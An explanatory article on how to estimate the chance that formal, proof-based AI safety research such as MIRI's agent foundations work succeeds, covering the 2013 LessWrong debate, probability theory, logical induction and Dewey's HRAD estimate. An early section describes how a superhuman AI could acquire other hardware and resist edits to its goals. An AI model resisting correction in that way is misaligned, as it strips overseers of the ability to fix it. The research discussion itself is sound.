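# Estimating the chance that a formal approach to AI safety will succeed when nothing like it has been tried

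## What formal approaches are, and how the question of their odds arose

A formal approach to AI safety tries to make AI safe using mathematical theory, goals written in a formal language, or proof. Engineers already use such methods where failure has severe consequences, as in autopilot software and processor design. Nobody has fully carried out such an approach for an AI system with general abilities at or above the human level, the kind that worries advocates of these approaches. Anyone deciding whether to fund or join this work therefore has to estimate its chance of success without any past successes to count.

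### Friendly AI and the missing second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the problem, coined the term Friendly AI for a very capable AI whose goals are reliably good for people. An older name for the mathematical pursuit of Friendly AI is "formal friendliness". In 2000 he, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its official purpose in those years was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky held that designers should build friendliness in from the start, according to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*.

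Most engineering becomes safe through failures. When a bridge falls, people find out why and build the next one better. MIRI's researchers doubted that this would work for a machine smarter than its makers. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains their reasoning. Today the operators of a faulty AI system can shut it down and edit its code. A system far beyond human ability might have acquired other hardware or launched more programs of its own before they tried this. It would also have an incentive to resist the edit, because with altered goals it would no longer work towards its current ones. A serious mistake in the first such system could therefore be impossible to fix.

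Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how a system will behave in a world containing things the test left out, and the evidence is weaker for more inventive systems. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program found a design that used the circuit board's tracks as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this design in a simulation containing only the features the experimenters thought relevant.

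Proof was also attractive because Yudkowsky expected an advanced AI to rewrite its own code many times, and even a small risk of error in each rewrite would add up. If, for illustration, each rewrite carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the system's goals, the goals would survive a million rewrites with a probability of (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%, and ten million rewrites with a probability of about 0.005%. By contrast, Yudkowsky noted in a 2005 mailing-list comment that if the underlying axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) reprints the comment.

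He and his colleagues did not treat this as certainty. MIRI took its cautionary cases from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could break his encryption scheme only by factoring a very large number, which cryptographers assume, but have never proved, is hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the scheme much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen, a kind of attack that Rabin's formal definition had left out. In another case, Boldyreva and colleagues published a signature scheme in 2007 with a four-page security proof. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed how to break the scheme; the proof contained an error that nobody had noticed.

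A proof about Friendly AI could go wrong in either way, and MIRI thought "friendly" much harder to define formally than "secure", since the definition involves a good deal of philosophy. Its staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because people took it to mean a 100% guarantee. They claimed instead that a design without a proof would definitely fail and that one with a proof might work. On this view, a proof is necessary for success, but the chance of success *given* a proof is still unknown.

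### Where the mathematics goes

MIRI's programme, highly reliable agent design (HRAD), looks for a complete and principled description of how an agent should reason and decide. Soares and Fallenstein compare this aim with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal mechanical player, which follows every line of play through a branching tree and works backwards from the ends. No computer can build the whole tree, but programmers can use the description as the ideal that their shortcuts approximate. HRAD seeks the equivalent for general intelligence. One of its concrete problems concerns an agent that designs a successor smarter than itself. Because the successor is smarter, the agent cannot check all its decisions beforehand and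 has to reason about them in general terms. It would argue that the successor acts only on what it can prove, that the successor uses the same logic as the agent, and that this logic proves only true things, so the successor's actions will be safe. But the agent cannot prove the last premise, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. Reasoning that assumes the premise anyway leads to contradiction. MIRI's researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, and by 2014 they had partial solutions in toy models.

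An agent can reason flawlessly and still pursue the wrong goal, so other work concerns how to write the goal down formally. Soares and Fallenstein consider a goal that raises no moral difficulties, producing as much diamond as possible, where "diamond" means a particular arrangement of carbon atoms. But the agent's model of the world may be a computer program that predicts what the agent will observe, and no part of that program need be labelled "carbon atom", so somebody has to specify how to find the atoms in it. Even if somebody does this for a model based on atomic physics, the instructions will no longer match anything in the model once the agent learns quantum physics and replaces it. Soares and Fallenstein call this problem ontology identification. They class it as agent design, so theories of agents and theories of goals overlap somewhat. "Flourishing humans" will presumably be much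 harder to define formally than diamond.

Proposals under the name guaranteed safe AI aim instead for a proof about a system's behaviour, which a verifier checks against a safety specification within a model of the world. Self-Aware Systems' *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013) pointed to safety-critical applications where such methods already worked. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposed extending them to neural networks. Researchers would first work out what a trained network computes, then turn that into a formal description they can reason about. The main difficulty is the model of the world, because a proof covers only what the model describes. Proving that an AI in charge of a chemical plant will never poison the neighbours requires a trustworthy account of the plant, the wind and human physiology, and probably of how night staff respond to alarms. *Mathematics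 for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), a paper for the British government's research funder ARIA, suggested that combining scientific world models with proofs may be the answer. ARIA's premises include that people will "eventually" be able to build models, open to human audit, that capture all the physical and social facts on which human flourishing depends. Much depends on how soon they can do so. In August 2026 the agency moved this work into a broader area called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

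### The question of 2013

For most of its first decade MIRI wrote foundational essays, ran conferences and built a community of readers. In 2013 it turned to mathematics. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one of Yudkowsky's colleagues reported having come to favour technical research at the beginning of that year. According to the same conversation, MIRI did not expect ordinary AI research to produce a formal design, because the fastest route to general AI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms, nothing like what one would build with safety in mind from the beginning.

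MIRI now wanted donors to pay for mathematics. Peter Hurford, a potential donor who now goes by Peter Wildeford, asked about its odds of success in a post titled *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded. Hurford had read the standard MIRI literature and had already asked once in an open thread, where nobody answered. Yudkowsky and others had argued that MIRI's chance was "medium", and Hurford wanted to know what that estimate rested on and what would count as success. This post drew 146 comments.

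Yudkowsky defended MIRI at length, though he also said that he did not know how to estimate probabilities of this sort. His most persistent critic was Carl Shulman, a MIRI research fellow, who thought that MIRI had reduced the risk of catastrophe, but by less than ten percentage points, and that "medium" was a big overestimate of its chance of making the difference. Wei Dai, who originated a decision theory that MIRI's researchers were studying, worried that some of the mathematics would bring dangerous AI closer. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, also took part, as did supporters and sceptics under pseudonyms. Rain gave MIRI about 10%. Yosarian2 put the chance that it would directly have a big impact at around 5%. Furcas expected almost certain failure all round, but guessed that if the future turned out well, there was "maybe 50%" that MIRI would have been valuable. These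 figures are not comparable, because Furcas's 50% assumes a good outcome, while Shulman was comparing the actual world with one in which MIRI never existed.

Hurford was comparing MIRI with other places to give. He belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where a donation or a career does the most good. *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* lists alternatives including 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers; the global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends; the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford; and a fund that would invest the money until better opportunities or better evidence turned up. A medium chance of averting a catastrophe would beat nearly anything on that list. If the chance were very small, the case for MIRI would have to depend on how large the benefit would be, and Yudkowsky had disowned arguments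 that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous benefit. Comments in public question sessions with MIRI in 2015 and 2016 link back to the thread.

### The probability one needs

A made-up example can introduce the few ideas used in the dispute. Ana, a mathematician, wonders whether anyone will prove a certain conjecture within ten years.

Her *credence* in a claim is her degree of belief in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. If she is equally willing to bet on the conjecture and on drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 40 of them red, her credence in the conjecture is 0.4.

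Ana then looks up 60 similar conjectures and finds that mathematicians proved 15 of them within ten years. The *base rate*, the share of past cases that had a given outcome, is 15/60, or 0.25, and the 60 conjectures are her reference class. Her hunch of 0.4 now looks too optimistic, so she drops it and takes 0.25 as her *prior*, her credence before she considers a particular piece of new evidence. She can also state it as *odds*, the probability of the claim divided by the probability of its negation, which here is 0.25/0.75, or 1 to 3.

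Now somebody proves a special case of the conjecture. Ana goes back to her records. Among conjectures that mathematicians went on to prove, 60% had a partial result like this by the same stage; among the others, 20% had one. The *likelihood ratio* tells her how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 0.6/0.2 = 3. Bayes's theorem then takes a simple form:

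new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/3 × 3 = 1

Odds of 1 to 1 correspond to a credence of 0.5. If no special case had appeared by that stage, that would also have been evidence. The ratio would have been 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, the odds 1 to 6, and her credence about 0.14.

Finally, a friend offers Ana a ticket that pays $1,000 if the proof arrives in time and nothing otherwise. The *expected value* of the ticket is the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. At a credence of 0.5, it is 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500, and at 0.14 it is about $140.

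Ana's estimate is easy because she has 60 conjectures to count. Nobody has completed even one attempt to make a superhuman AI safe by mathematics, so the first question is whether a probability means anything in such a case. If it does, the estimator needs to say exactly which event the number refers to, split that event into steps, and look for past efforts similar enough to serve as a reference class. Where no such efforts exist, the estimator has to base a prior on not knowing how hard the problem is. The estimator then adjusts the prior up or down in light of the research results so far and the judgements of other people, who disagree widely. A donor still has to decide whether odds like these are worth the money when the alternatives look catastrophic. That decision is hardest when the probability is tiny and the evidence for it is so weak that multiplying it by the value of success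 may not be a sound way to choose.

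## Whether a probability can be given at all

Ana could count 60 past conjectures, but a donor who read about MIRI in 2013 had no completed attempts like MIRI's to count. Some economists and computer scientists doubt that anyone can give a meaningful probability in such a case. Whether they are right depends partly on what a probability is.

### Frequencies and bets

Many statisticians define a probability as a frequency, the share of trials in a long series that turn out a given way. A coin has a probability of heads because people can toss it again and again. But there will be only one first superhuman AI, so on this definition the success of a formal approach has no probability. Someone estimating the chance could create a series by grouping the approach with other research projects, but each grouping would give a different frequency.

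Some definitions of probability cover single events and don't require a series of trials. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes treated probability as an objective relation between propositions, roughly the degree to which the evidence supports a claim. Frank Ramsey attacked this idea in a review the following year, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* recounts. He later treated probability as a person's degree of belief instead, measured by what that person would bet. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, independently arrived at much the same view. In an example from the philosopher Alan Hájek, a person whose degree of belief in heads is ½ values a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents. Likewise, a person whose degree of belief in the success of a formal approach is 0.05 values a $1 bet on it at 5 cents.

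Credences still have to follow the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a person with a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation. This person will pay 51 cents for a $1 ticket on the claim and 51 cents for one on its negation. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the person spends $1.02 to receive $1 and loses 2 cents whatever happens. If both credences were 0.49, the person would sell the two tickets to a bookmaker for 98 cents and owe $1, again losing 2 cents. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and anyone whose credences break the rules of probability is open to one.

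Ramsey mentioned this argument only in passing, and philosophers still disagree about what it shows. It certainly doesn't show which number to choose. A donor who gives a formal approach a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure avoids a certain loss just as well as one who gives it 0.1% and 99.9%. It also doesn't show that everybody must have a number, because it assumes a single price at which a person would both buy and sell. Someone who would pay at most 2 cents for a ticket and sell one only for 20 cents or more can also avoid a certain loss, as can someone who declines to bet.

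Bets are also a poor measure of credence when the outcome changes what money is worth. Suppose a donor gives a formal approach a 5% chance of success and humanity a 50% chance of surviving by any route, including this one. The donor can choose between $1,000 if the approach succeeds and $1,000 if somebody draws a red ball from an urn, with either prize payable after the danger has passed. If the approach succeeds, humanity survives and the donor can use the money, whereas a prize won from the urn is worthless half the time. The donor will therefore be indifferent between the bets when 10% of the balls are red, because 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, and an observer who inferred the donor's credence from this choice would get 10%, twice the true figure.

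### Uncertainty that nobody can measure

In 1921, the year Keynes published his treatise, the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but knows from experience what share will, and can treat the loss as a regular cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has no such record to use, because the situation is too unlike any other. Keynes took a similar view in 1937, when he wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war, or of a new invention becoming obsolete: "We simply do not know." He added that people have to act anyway, and do so as if they had calculated the probabilities. His treatise had gone further, arguing that some probabilities cannot even be ranked. If the barometer is high but the clouds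 are black, rain may be neither more likely than no rain, nor less likely, nor equally likely.

Keynes claimed that degrees of probability cannot always be expressed as numbers. In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey responded by using bets to assign the numbers. But if someone is forced to name a price for a bet, the price may reflect nothing except that they had to name one.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, and subjective judgement. They argue that none of these works for the risk of human extinction from AI. Some of their objections apply better than others to a research programme.

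Insurers use induction when they estimate a driver's accident risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor find no comparable record for extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried comparing it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these shows whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters have more evidence about whether a research programme will succeed, because people have started many, including some that sought proofs about complicated machines, and have seen some succeed and others fail. People can dispute how closely those programmes resemble MIRI's, but forecasters can at least count how many succeeded.

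Astronomers can deduce the chance of a large asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small ones and know enough about how frequency falls with size to extrapolate to impacts larger than any they have seen. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress or of governance. The same objection applies fully to research, since there is no known law for calculating the chance of a complete theory of reliable agents from the number of partial solutions to the Löbian obstacle.

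The remaining basis for a probability is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor look at the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which AI experts and forecasters with good track records spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, with a quarter of them at 0.25% or below and a quarter at 12% or above. The forecasters' median was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the kind of speculation that anybody might offer.

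Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that past accuracy cannot show whom to trust about rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure of seeing the first one ahead, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule or about a trillion under the Brier score, the two standard ways of scoring forecasts. The argument is weaker if a research route's chance of success isn't tiny. By the same formula, if the second forecaster never went below 10%, roughly ten thousand forecasts would be enough under the logarithmic rule, though few people make that many in a lifetime. Research also produces intermediate results, which allow people to check forecasts within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think forecasting AI milestones is feasible if the forecaster defines them well.

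Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI may be too high. Many AI researchers chose the field because they believed that AI could change the world, and people who already think an AI catastrophe is likely may be more inclined to take up forecasting. Similarly, people who expect a research programme to succeed are more likely to join it, so those who know the most about its prospects were probably optimistic from the start.

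Despite these criticisms, they don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and they accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers. Their concern is with governments, which owe people an explanation before restricting their freedom, for instance by banning the open release of AI models. A private donor to MIRI restricts nobody's freedom. ARIA owes taxpayers reasons for how it spends their money, but funding mathematics imposes much less on them than a ban would.

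One reader replied below the essay that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a judgement of probability. The reply also applies to funding. A donor who would support MIRI if its chance were above 5%, but refuses because nobody can know its chance, acts just like a donor who has put it below 5%. The first donor is still acting on an estimate, but one that is harder to examine because it is unstated. Narayanan and Kapoor can still be right that there may be almost no evidence for the number a donor needs.

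### Yudkowsky's refusal

In the comments on *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, Shulman told Yudkowsky that donors needed an estimate of MIRI's chance of success. Yudkowsky disagreed, because he thought donors could compare how plausibly each available plan led to an acceptable outcome without assigning absolute probabilities. In his experience, ambitious projects succeed by routes that nobody foresaw, after the plans have changed and the parts that looked slow have turned out to be quick. He said he had no idea how to estimate probabilities like that.

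Yudkowsky asked instead whether any other plan did more to address the hardest part of the problem without relying on a miracle from someone else. Furcas suggested that he might have a probability interval in mind, with a very low midpoint and an upper end high enough to justify the work. Yudkowsky rejected this too, saying he knew of no even-handed rule for dismissing Friendly AI as impossible that wouldn't also have ruled out Google and Apple in their early days.

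Shulman thought there was such a rule. Statistics on start-up companies, together with what was known about the founders, would have given Apple a medium chance of doing fairly well and a chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 of becoming enormous. The second chance is small but not zero, so an investor can still use it. Shulman pointed out that MIRI was asking for money and time that people could use elsewhere. To compare it with the alternatives, donors had to consider when advanced AI would arrive, how competent other institutions would be, how useful MIRI's line of research was, and whether other researchers would do the same work anyway. They therefore needed either good arguments on each point or an extraordinary reason to trust Yudkowsky's judgement of them all.

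Ranking plans by plausibility works when they aim at the same result, but not when a donor is choosing between MIRI and a malaria charity. The donor may be certain that the charity is more likely to achieve its aim and still not know where to give, because averting a catastrophe would be worth far more than what the same money could do against malaria. If it would be worth a million times more, the donor needs to know whether a gift to MIRI is more than a millionth as likely to achieve its aim as a gift to the charity. Answering that requires a numerical estimate, though a very rough one is enough.

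Even among plans with the same aim, attacking the hardest part directly may not be best. Shulman asked Yudkowsky to imagine the year 1960 and choose either ten smart people working on Friendly AI until 1980 or a billion dollars, a large movement and several research teams starting in 1990. Yudkowsky said he would rather have both. He resisted the request for a probability in the abstract, but when Shulman listed the options real donors were considering, he welcomed the list and asked for concrete alternatives in future.

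Others wondered whether Yudkowsky had a further reason for avoiding an estimate. Shulman recalled him saying that he needed to believe in success in order to work productively. Yudkowsky denied ever saying this and asked Anna Salamon about it. She ran the Center for Applied Rationality, a group close to MIRI that taught reasoning skills. He then had her email posted in the thread. Salamon wrote that she had never heard him openly endorse holding a false belief. But he had mentioned more than once that it would be hard to do first-rate research on such problems while expecting a 1% chance of success, and he had often avoided giving estimates or discouraged others from giving them. She and some others thought this might be a way of protecting a belief from scrutiny. She also admitted that she had been a little afraid of disturbing his motivation. Yudkowsky explained that the question annoyed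 him because it "forces you into appearing arrogant". Another participant sympathised, but answered that donors choosing between ways of reducing AI risk would find the estimate useful.

Given Salamon's worry, a donor cannot tell how much of Yudkowsky's confidence came from knowledge of the problem and how much from the need to keep working on it. The worry doesn't show that he was too optimistic.

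Philosophers have asked whether confidence of the second kind is always a mistake. A smoker who resolves to quit has good evidence that most such resolutions fail, but resolving sincerely seems to require believing that one will succeed. Marušić (2015) argues in *Evidence and agency* that people can rationally hold such a belief when the matter is important to them. In *Agency and Evidence*, he and John Schwenkler consider a runner who hopes to enter a marathon that allocates its places by lottery. The runner should go by the odds when predicting whether they will win a place, because that isn't up to them, but keeping up the training is. Marušić and Schwenkler argue that beliefs about what is up to us need not depend on evidence in the usual way, because their purpose is to bring about what is believed.

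This would allow a mathematician working on a formal approach to believe that she will still be working on it in ten years, even if she has a poor record of keeping such resolutions. It wouldn't allow her to believe that a solution exists or that she will find it before somebody builds a dangerous AI, since neither is up to her. Even the first belief can do harm if it makes her ignore the evidence and so fail to prepare. A gambler who expects to relapse can ask casinos to ban him, and a research team that expects to run out of time can publish its partial results in a form that others can use. Very little of the work is up to a donor, so she needs a prediction, whatever she may believe.

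### Questions whose answers are already fixed

Some of the donor's uncertainty is about mathematics, such as whether the Löbian obstacle has a complete solution. The answer is fixed but unknown, like the 10^100th digit of π. Ordinary probability theory distributes probability over the ways the world could be, and mathematical truths hold in all of them, so it gives "a proof exists" a probability of 1 if a proof exists and 0 if none does. It can't represent logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows.

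People cannot meet this standard. Suppose Ana has a credence of 0.4 in a statement that is a theorem. She will sell for 40 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, so she is certain to lose 60 cents. She is therefore open to a Dutch book, even if no bookmaker knows enough to exploit it. Ana's original question was whether anybody would prove her conjecture within ten years, which depends on people as well as mathematics. But nobody can prove a false conjecture, so if hers was false, a reasoner who knew all mathematical truths would have put the chance of a proof at 0 rather than 0.25.

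In "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking relaxed the standard. For Hacking, something is possible for a person if they don't know it is false, and knowing some facts doesn't mean knowing everything that follows from them. Ana can then have a credence of 0.4 in a theorem without being irrational, and she can learn by working out a proof, just as she can by doing an experiment. But if she has noticed no relevant implications, 0.4 and 0.001 are equally acceptable under Hacking's standard.

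*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, sets a stricter standard. Its algorithm works like a stock market in which every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the algorithm's credence in the statement. A separate process slowly lists theorems. The traders are computer programs that run reasonably fast and look for patterns in the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The algorithm meets this condition by simulating the traders and setting each day's prices so that the traders cannot jointly make unlimited gains.

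Suppose the market kept pricing shares in "this digit is a 7" at 50 cents for successive distant digits of π. A trader could get rich by selling them, since only about a tenth of the digits would be 7s. The prices must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits better than that. The market also comes to price many kinds of theorem highly long before the slower process proves them, and in the limit its prices obey the ordinary rules of probability. So one can hold principled credences between 0 and 1 on questions whose answers are already fixed.

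But these guarantees only concern the long run. Someone could replace the prices for the first million days with arbitrary ones and the market would still satisfy the condition, so the condition puts no limits on today's price for any single unproved statement. The algorithm is also far too slow to use in practice, and it can only price statements written in a formal language. Nobody has managed to write "there is an AI design that is reliably good for people" in such a language.

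### A point, an interval, a ranking or nothing

An estimator who gives no number avoids false precision and doesn't influence anyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor think this influence matters because forecasters may anchor on published medians when they have little other evidence. Giving no number is reasonable when no decision depends on the answer. Ranking approaches by their chance of success is harder than giving no estimate but easier than giving a number, and it can be enough for a funder choosing between two formal programmes with the same goal and similar costs. But some pairs may be impossible to rank, as in Keynes's example of the clouds.

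A single number is the most useful form of estimate for decisions. The estimator can multiply it by the value of success, revise it with a likelihood ratio and compare it with what happens. However, the number doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A 5% based on a thousand similar cases looks the same as a 5% that somebody guessed.

A probability can be given as an interval instead of a single number. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* describes finding the ends of the interval by asking oneself at what odds one would bet for a claim and at what odds against it. Someone who would risk $1 to win $99 on the success of a research programme, but wouldn't accept a smaller prize, puts its chance at 1% or more. If the same person would risk up to $9 to win $1 on its failure, they put the chance of success at 10% or less. On one view that GiveWell sets out, a narrow interval is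 a sign of rigour, because it suggests that the person has introspected well.

Introspection won't help much if the gap comes from ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives the example of an observer who has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star and at most four do, so the probability of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, though an observer going by the visible sides might say 1/3. Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, and 4/6 its Plausibility, meaning what remains after removing the evidence against it. The difference of 3/6 is ignorance, which the observer can reduce only by seeing more sides.

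Lohn's arithmetic for estimates of catastrophe also applies to research. An expert who gives a programme a 25% chance may have strong evidence on both sides and assign 0.25 to success, 0.75 to failure and nothing to ignorance. Or the expert may have little evidence and assign 0.001 to success, 0.003 to failure and 0.996 to ignorance, which also gives 25% because 0.001/(0.001 + 0.003) is 0.25. The Plausibility of success is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second. A donor might reasonably pay for more investigation in the second case but not in the first. Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on a probability, particularly when they combine the views of experts who contradict one another.

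The philosopher Adam Elga objected to intervals in "Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp" (2010). He considered two bets on the same claim, one offered just after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. At a credence of p, the first bet has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive when p is below 0.6. The second has an expected value of 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive when p is above 0.4. Any one value of p therefore makes at least one bet attractive. But someone whose interval runs from 0.1 to 0.8, and who accepts only bets that look good across the whole interval, will refuse the first because it looks bad at 0.8 and the second because it looks bad at 0.1. They give up a certain $5. A donor might make the same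 mistake by refusing to fund a formal programme in case it fails, and then refusing to fund a fallback plan in case the programme succeeds.

Defenders of intervals reply that the fault lies in the rule for choosing, not in the interval. A person who knows that both bets are coming can evaluate them together and take both. Elga anticipated this reply and argued that it would make the value of the second bet depend on whether the person took the first, even though the first can no longer affect what the second pays. Another reply is that people can act on one probability within their interval while admitting that the evidence would support others. They avoid Elga's loss if they use the same probability for both bets, but they then act as if they had a single probability instead of an interval.

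Having only an interval may not matter much to a donor. If the interval is 1% to 10%, the donor can act on 3% and then check whether the decision would change at either end. If funding the programme is right at both 1% and 10%, the donor needn't narrow the interval before giving. If it is right only above 6%, more evidence about the odds might be worth paying for.

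## Defining success and splitting it into steps

A donor can't use a probability range of 1% to 10% without first deciding which event it refers to. Many of the people who argued about MIRI's chances in 2013 had different events in mind.

### Progress and success

In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, Yudkowsky said success "most obviously" meant building a Friendly AI. He thought it dangerous for MIRI to aim at less, because people who don't intend to solve a problem themselves are unlikely to confront its hardest parts. But he said he wouldn't feel he had let the donors down if MIRI closed and other people reused its work.

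He then asked why anyone would doubt that funding workshops and researchers would produce progress, as it does on ordinary mathematical problems. Furcas replied that the doubt was about success, not progress, because MIRI was racing against researchers with an easier problem, and getting 80% of the way would be worth nothing if everyone died first.

Shulman and another commenter disagreed for some time about whether MIRI would prove "valuable" before noticing they meant different things by the word. Shulman meant that MIRI would make the difference between catastrophe and survival. The other commenter would have called MIRI valuable if its writing led someone like Bill Gates or the AI researcher Peter Norvig to take up the problem a couple of years sooner.

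At least four events go by the name of success. The researchers may solve their technical problems in time, before anyone builds a dangerous AI. Their solution may fit the kind of AI that people actually build. The developers of that AI may use the solution. And by using it they may avert a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. If each event requires the ones before it, the chance of the whole sequence is

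P(solved) × P(fits, given solved) × P(used, given solved and fits) × P(averts, given solved, fits and used)

Yudkowsky's definition combines the first three events, since a group that builds a Friendly AI has solved the problem for its own design and used the solution. A group that supplies theory to other developers can fail at each of these steps separately. A donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe needs the product of the probabilities of all the steps, and an estimate that leaves any out will be too high.

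### Dewey's estimate for HRAD

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published an estimate for HRAD, MIRI's research on how an agent should reason and decide. He estimated the chance that HRAD, if it reached a high level of maturity, would significantly help researchers build AI that does what people intend, around the time when advanced AI of any kind first becomes possible.

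Dewey gave about a 25% chance, with a question mark, that HRAD would apply to advanced AI at all. He gave about a 20% chance that a mature HRAD would help significantly if researchers did relatively little other safety work. His estimate fell to about 10% when he accounted for other safety work, and he thought this was the estimate that mattered for decisions.

Dewey doubted that HRAD would apply partly because of its method, which he understood as a search for axioms that completely describe some aspect of reasoning. He had found no case where such a description had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. The nearest example was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes and favours the simple ones. No computer can run AIXI. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told Dewey that it inspired them, but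 he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed. Engineers would also have to approximate any axioms HRAD produced, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the axioms attractive. Even if someone could describe a neural network as a rough version of an ideal reasoner, the description might not help anyone see how the network would fail. Much of Dewey's 25% estimate came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look much like the machine learning of 2017.

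The step from 25% to 20% reflects HRAD's lack of strong advocates among AI researchers, including those who had reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy in 2016. Dewey knew this evidence could mislead, because MIRI's decision theory had few advocates among philosophers even though he believed it was a significant advance in philosophy. He blamed social dynamics and poor communication for that, but he didn't think they explained HRAD's lack of advocates, partly because AI researchers had responded warmly to other topics MIRI had proposed.

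Dewey made the last reduction, from 20% to 10%, because of a rival approach that he took largely from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Developers would train an AI to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval. The AI wouldn't have to imitate human judgement perfectly, because even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they don't want to be killed. Dewey gave about 75%, again with a question mark, to the claim that this approach was more promising than HRAD. If he had treated that as a separate step, he would have multiplied 20% by 25% and got 5%. His 10% leaves some room for both approaches to matter, and he allowed that part of HRAD, such as a theory of logical uncertainty, might be needed to make the rival approach reliable.

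Dewey's 10% assumes that HRAD matures in time, so HRAD's overall chance of success is 10% multiplied by the chance of that happening. If HRAD has a one-in-two chance of maturing in time, Dewey's figure implies a 5% chance of success; if the chance is one in ten, it implies 1%. The 10% already covers adoption as well as whether the theory fits, because HRAD can't significantly help developers who ignore it. Multiplying by a separate chance of adoption would count adoption twice.

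Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied publicly but gave no number of his own. He thought AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using, such as penalties for complexity and searching through a tree of options. He pointed to Shannon, Turing and Bayes as better precedents, whose basic theory helps engineers see which tools suit a problem and whether they are making progress. Machine-learning researchers use Bayesian arguments to justify their methods, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be similarly useful.

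Soares also clarified that HRAD was meant to prevent mistakes in early decisions that look small. In the early 1970s, for example, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start, and programmers were still dealing with the security holes decades later. Soares didn't expect the code of an advanced AI to be free of bugs, or proven safe, before it was worth running. He thought a serious flaw would most likely mean that the system didn't work, or that it was plainly misaligned and its developers couldn't find out how to fix it in a reasonable time.

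Dewey and Soares were partly estimating different events. Dewey's 25% is for axioms that describe an advanced AI well enough to use. Soares was defending something looser, a theory that leaves designers less confused. Issa Rice, who later turned the analysis into a paper with David Manheim, separated three cases for HRAD along these lines:

- Researchers become less confused about matters like logical uncertainty, and this helps developers to foresee, notice and explain safety problems. An imprecise theory would be enough.
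- Researchers find a theory of rationality so precise that somebody can build an agent from the ground up and understand why it is safe.
- Researchers find a precise theory that predicts the behaviour of any agent, including one that somebody else has made by machine learning.

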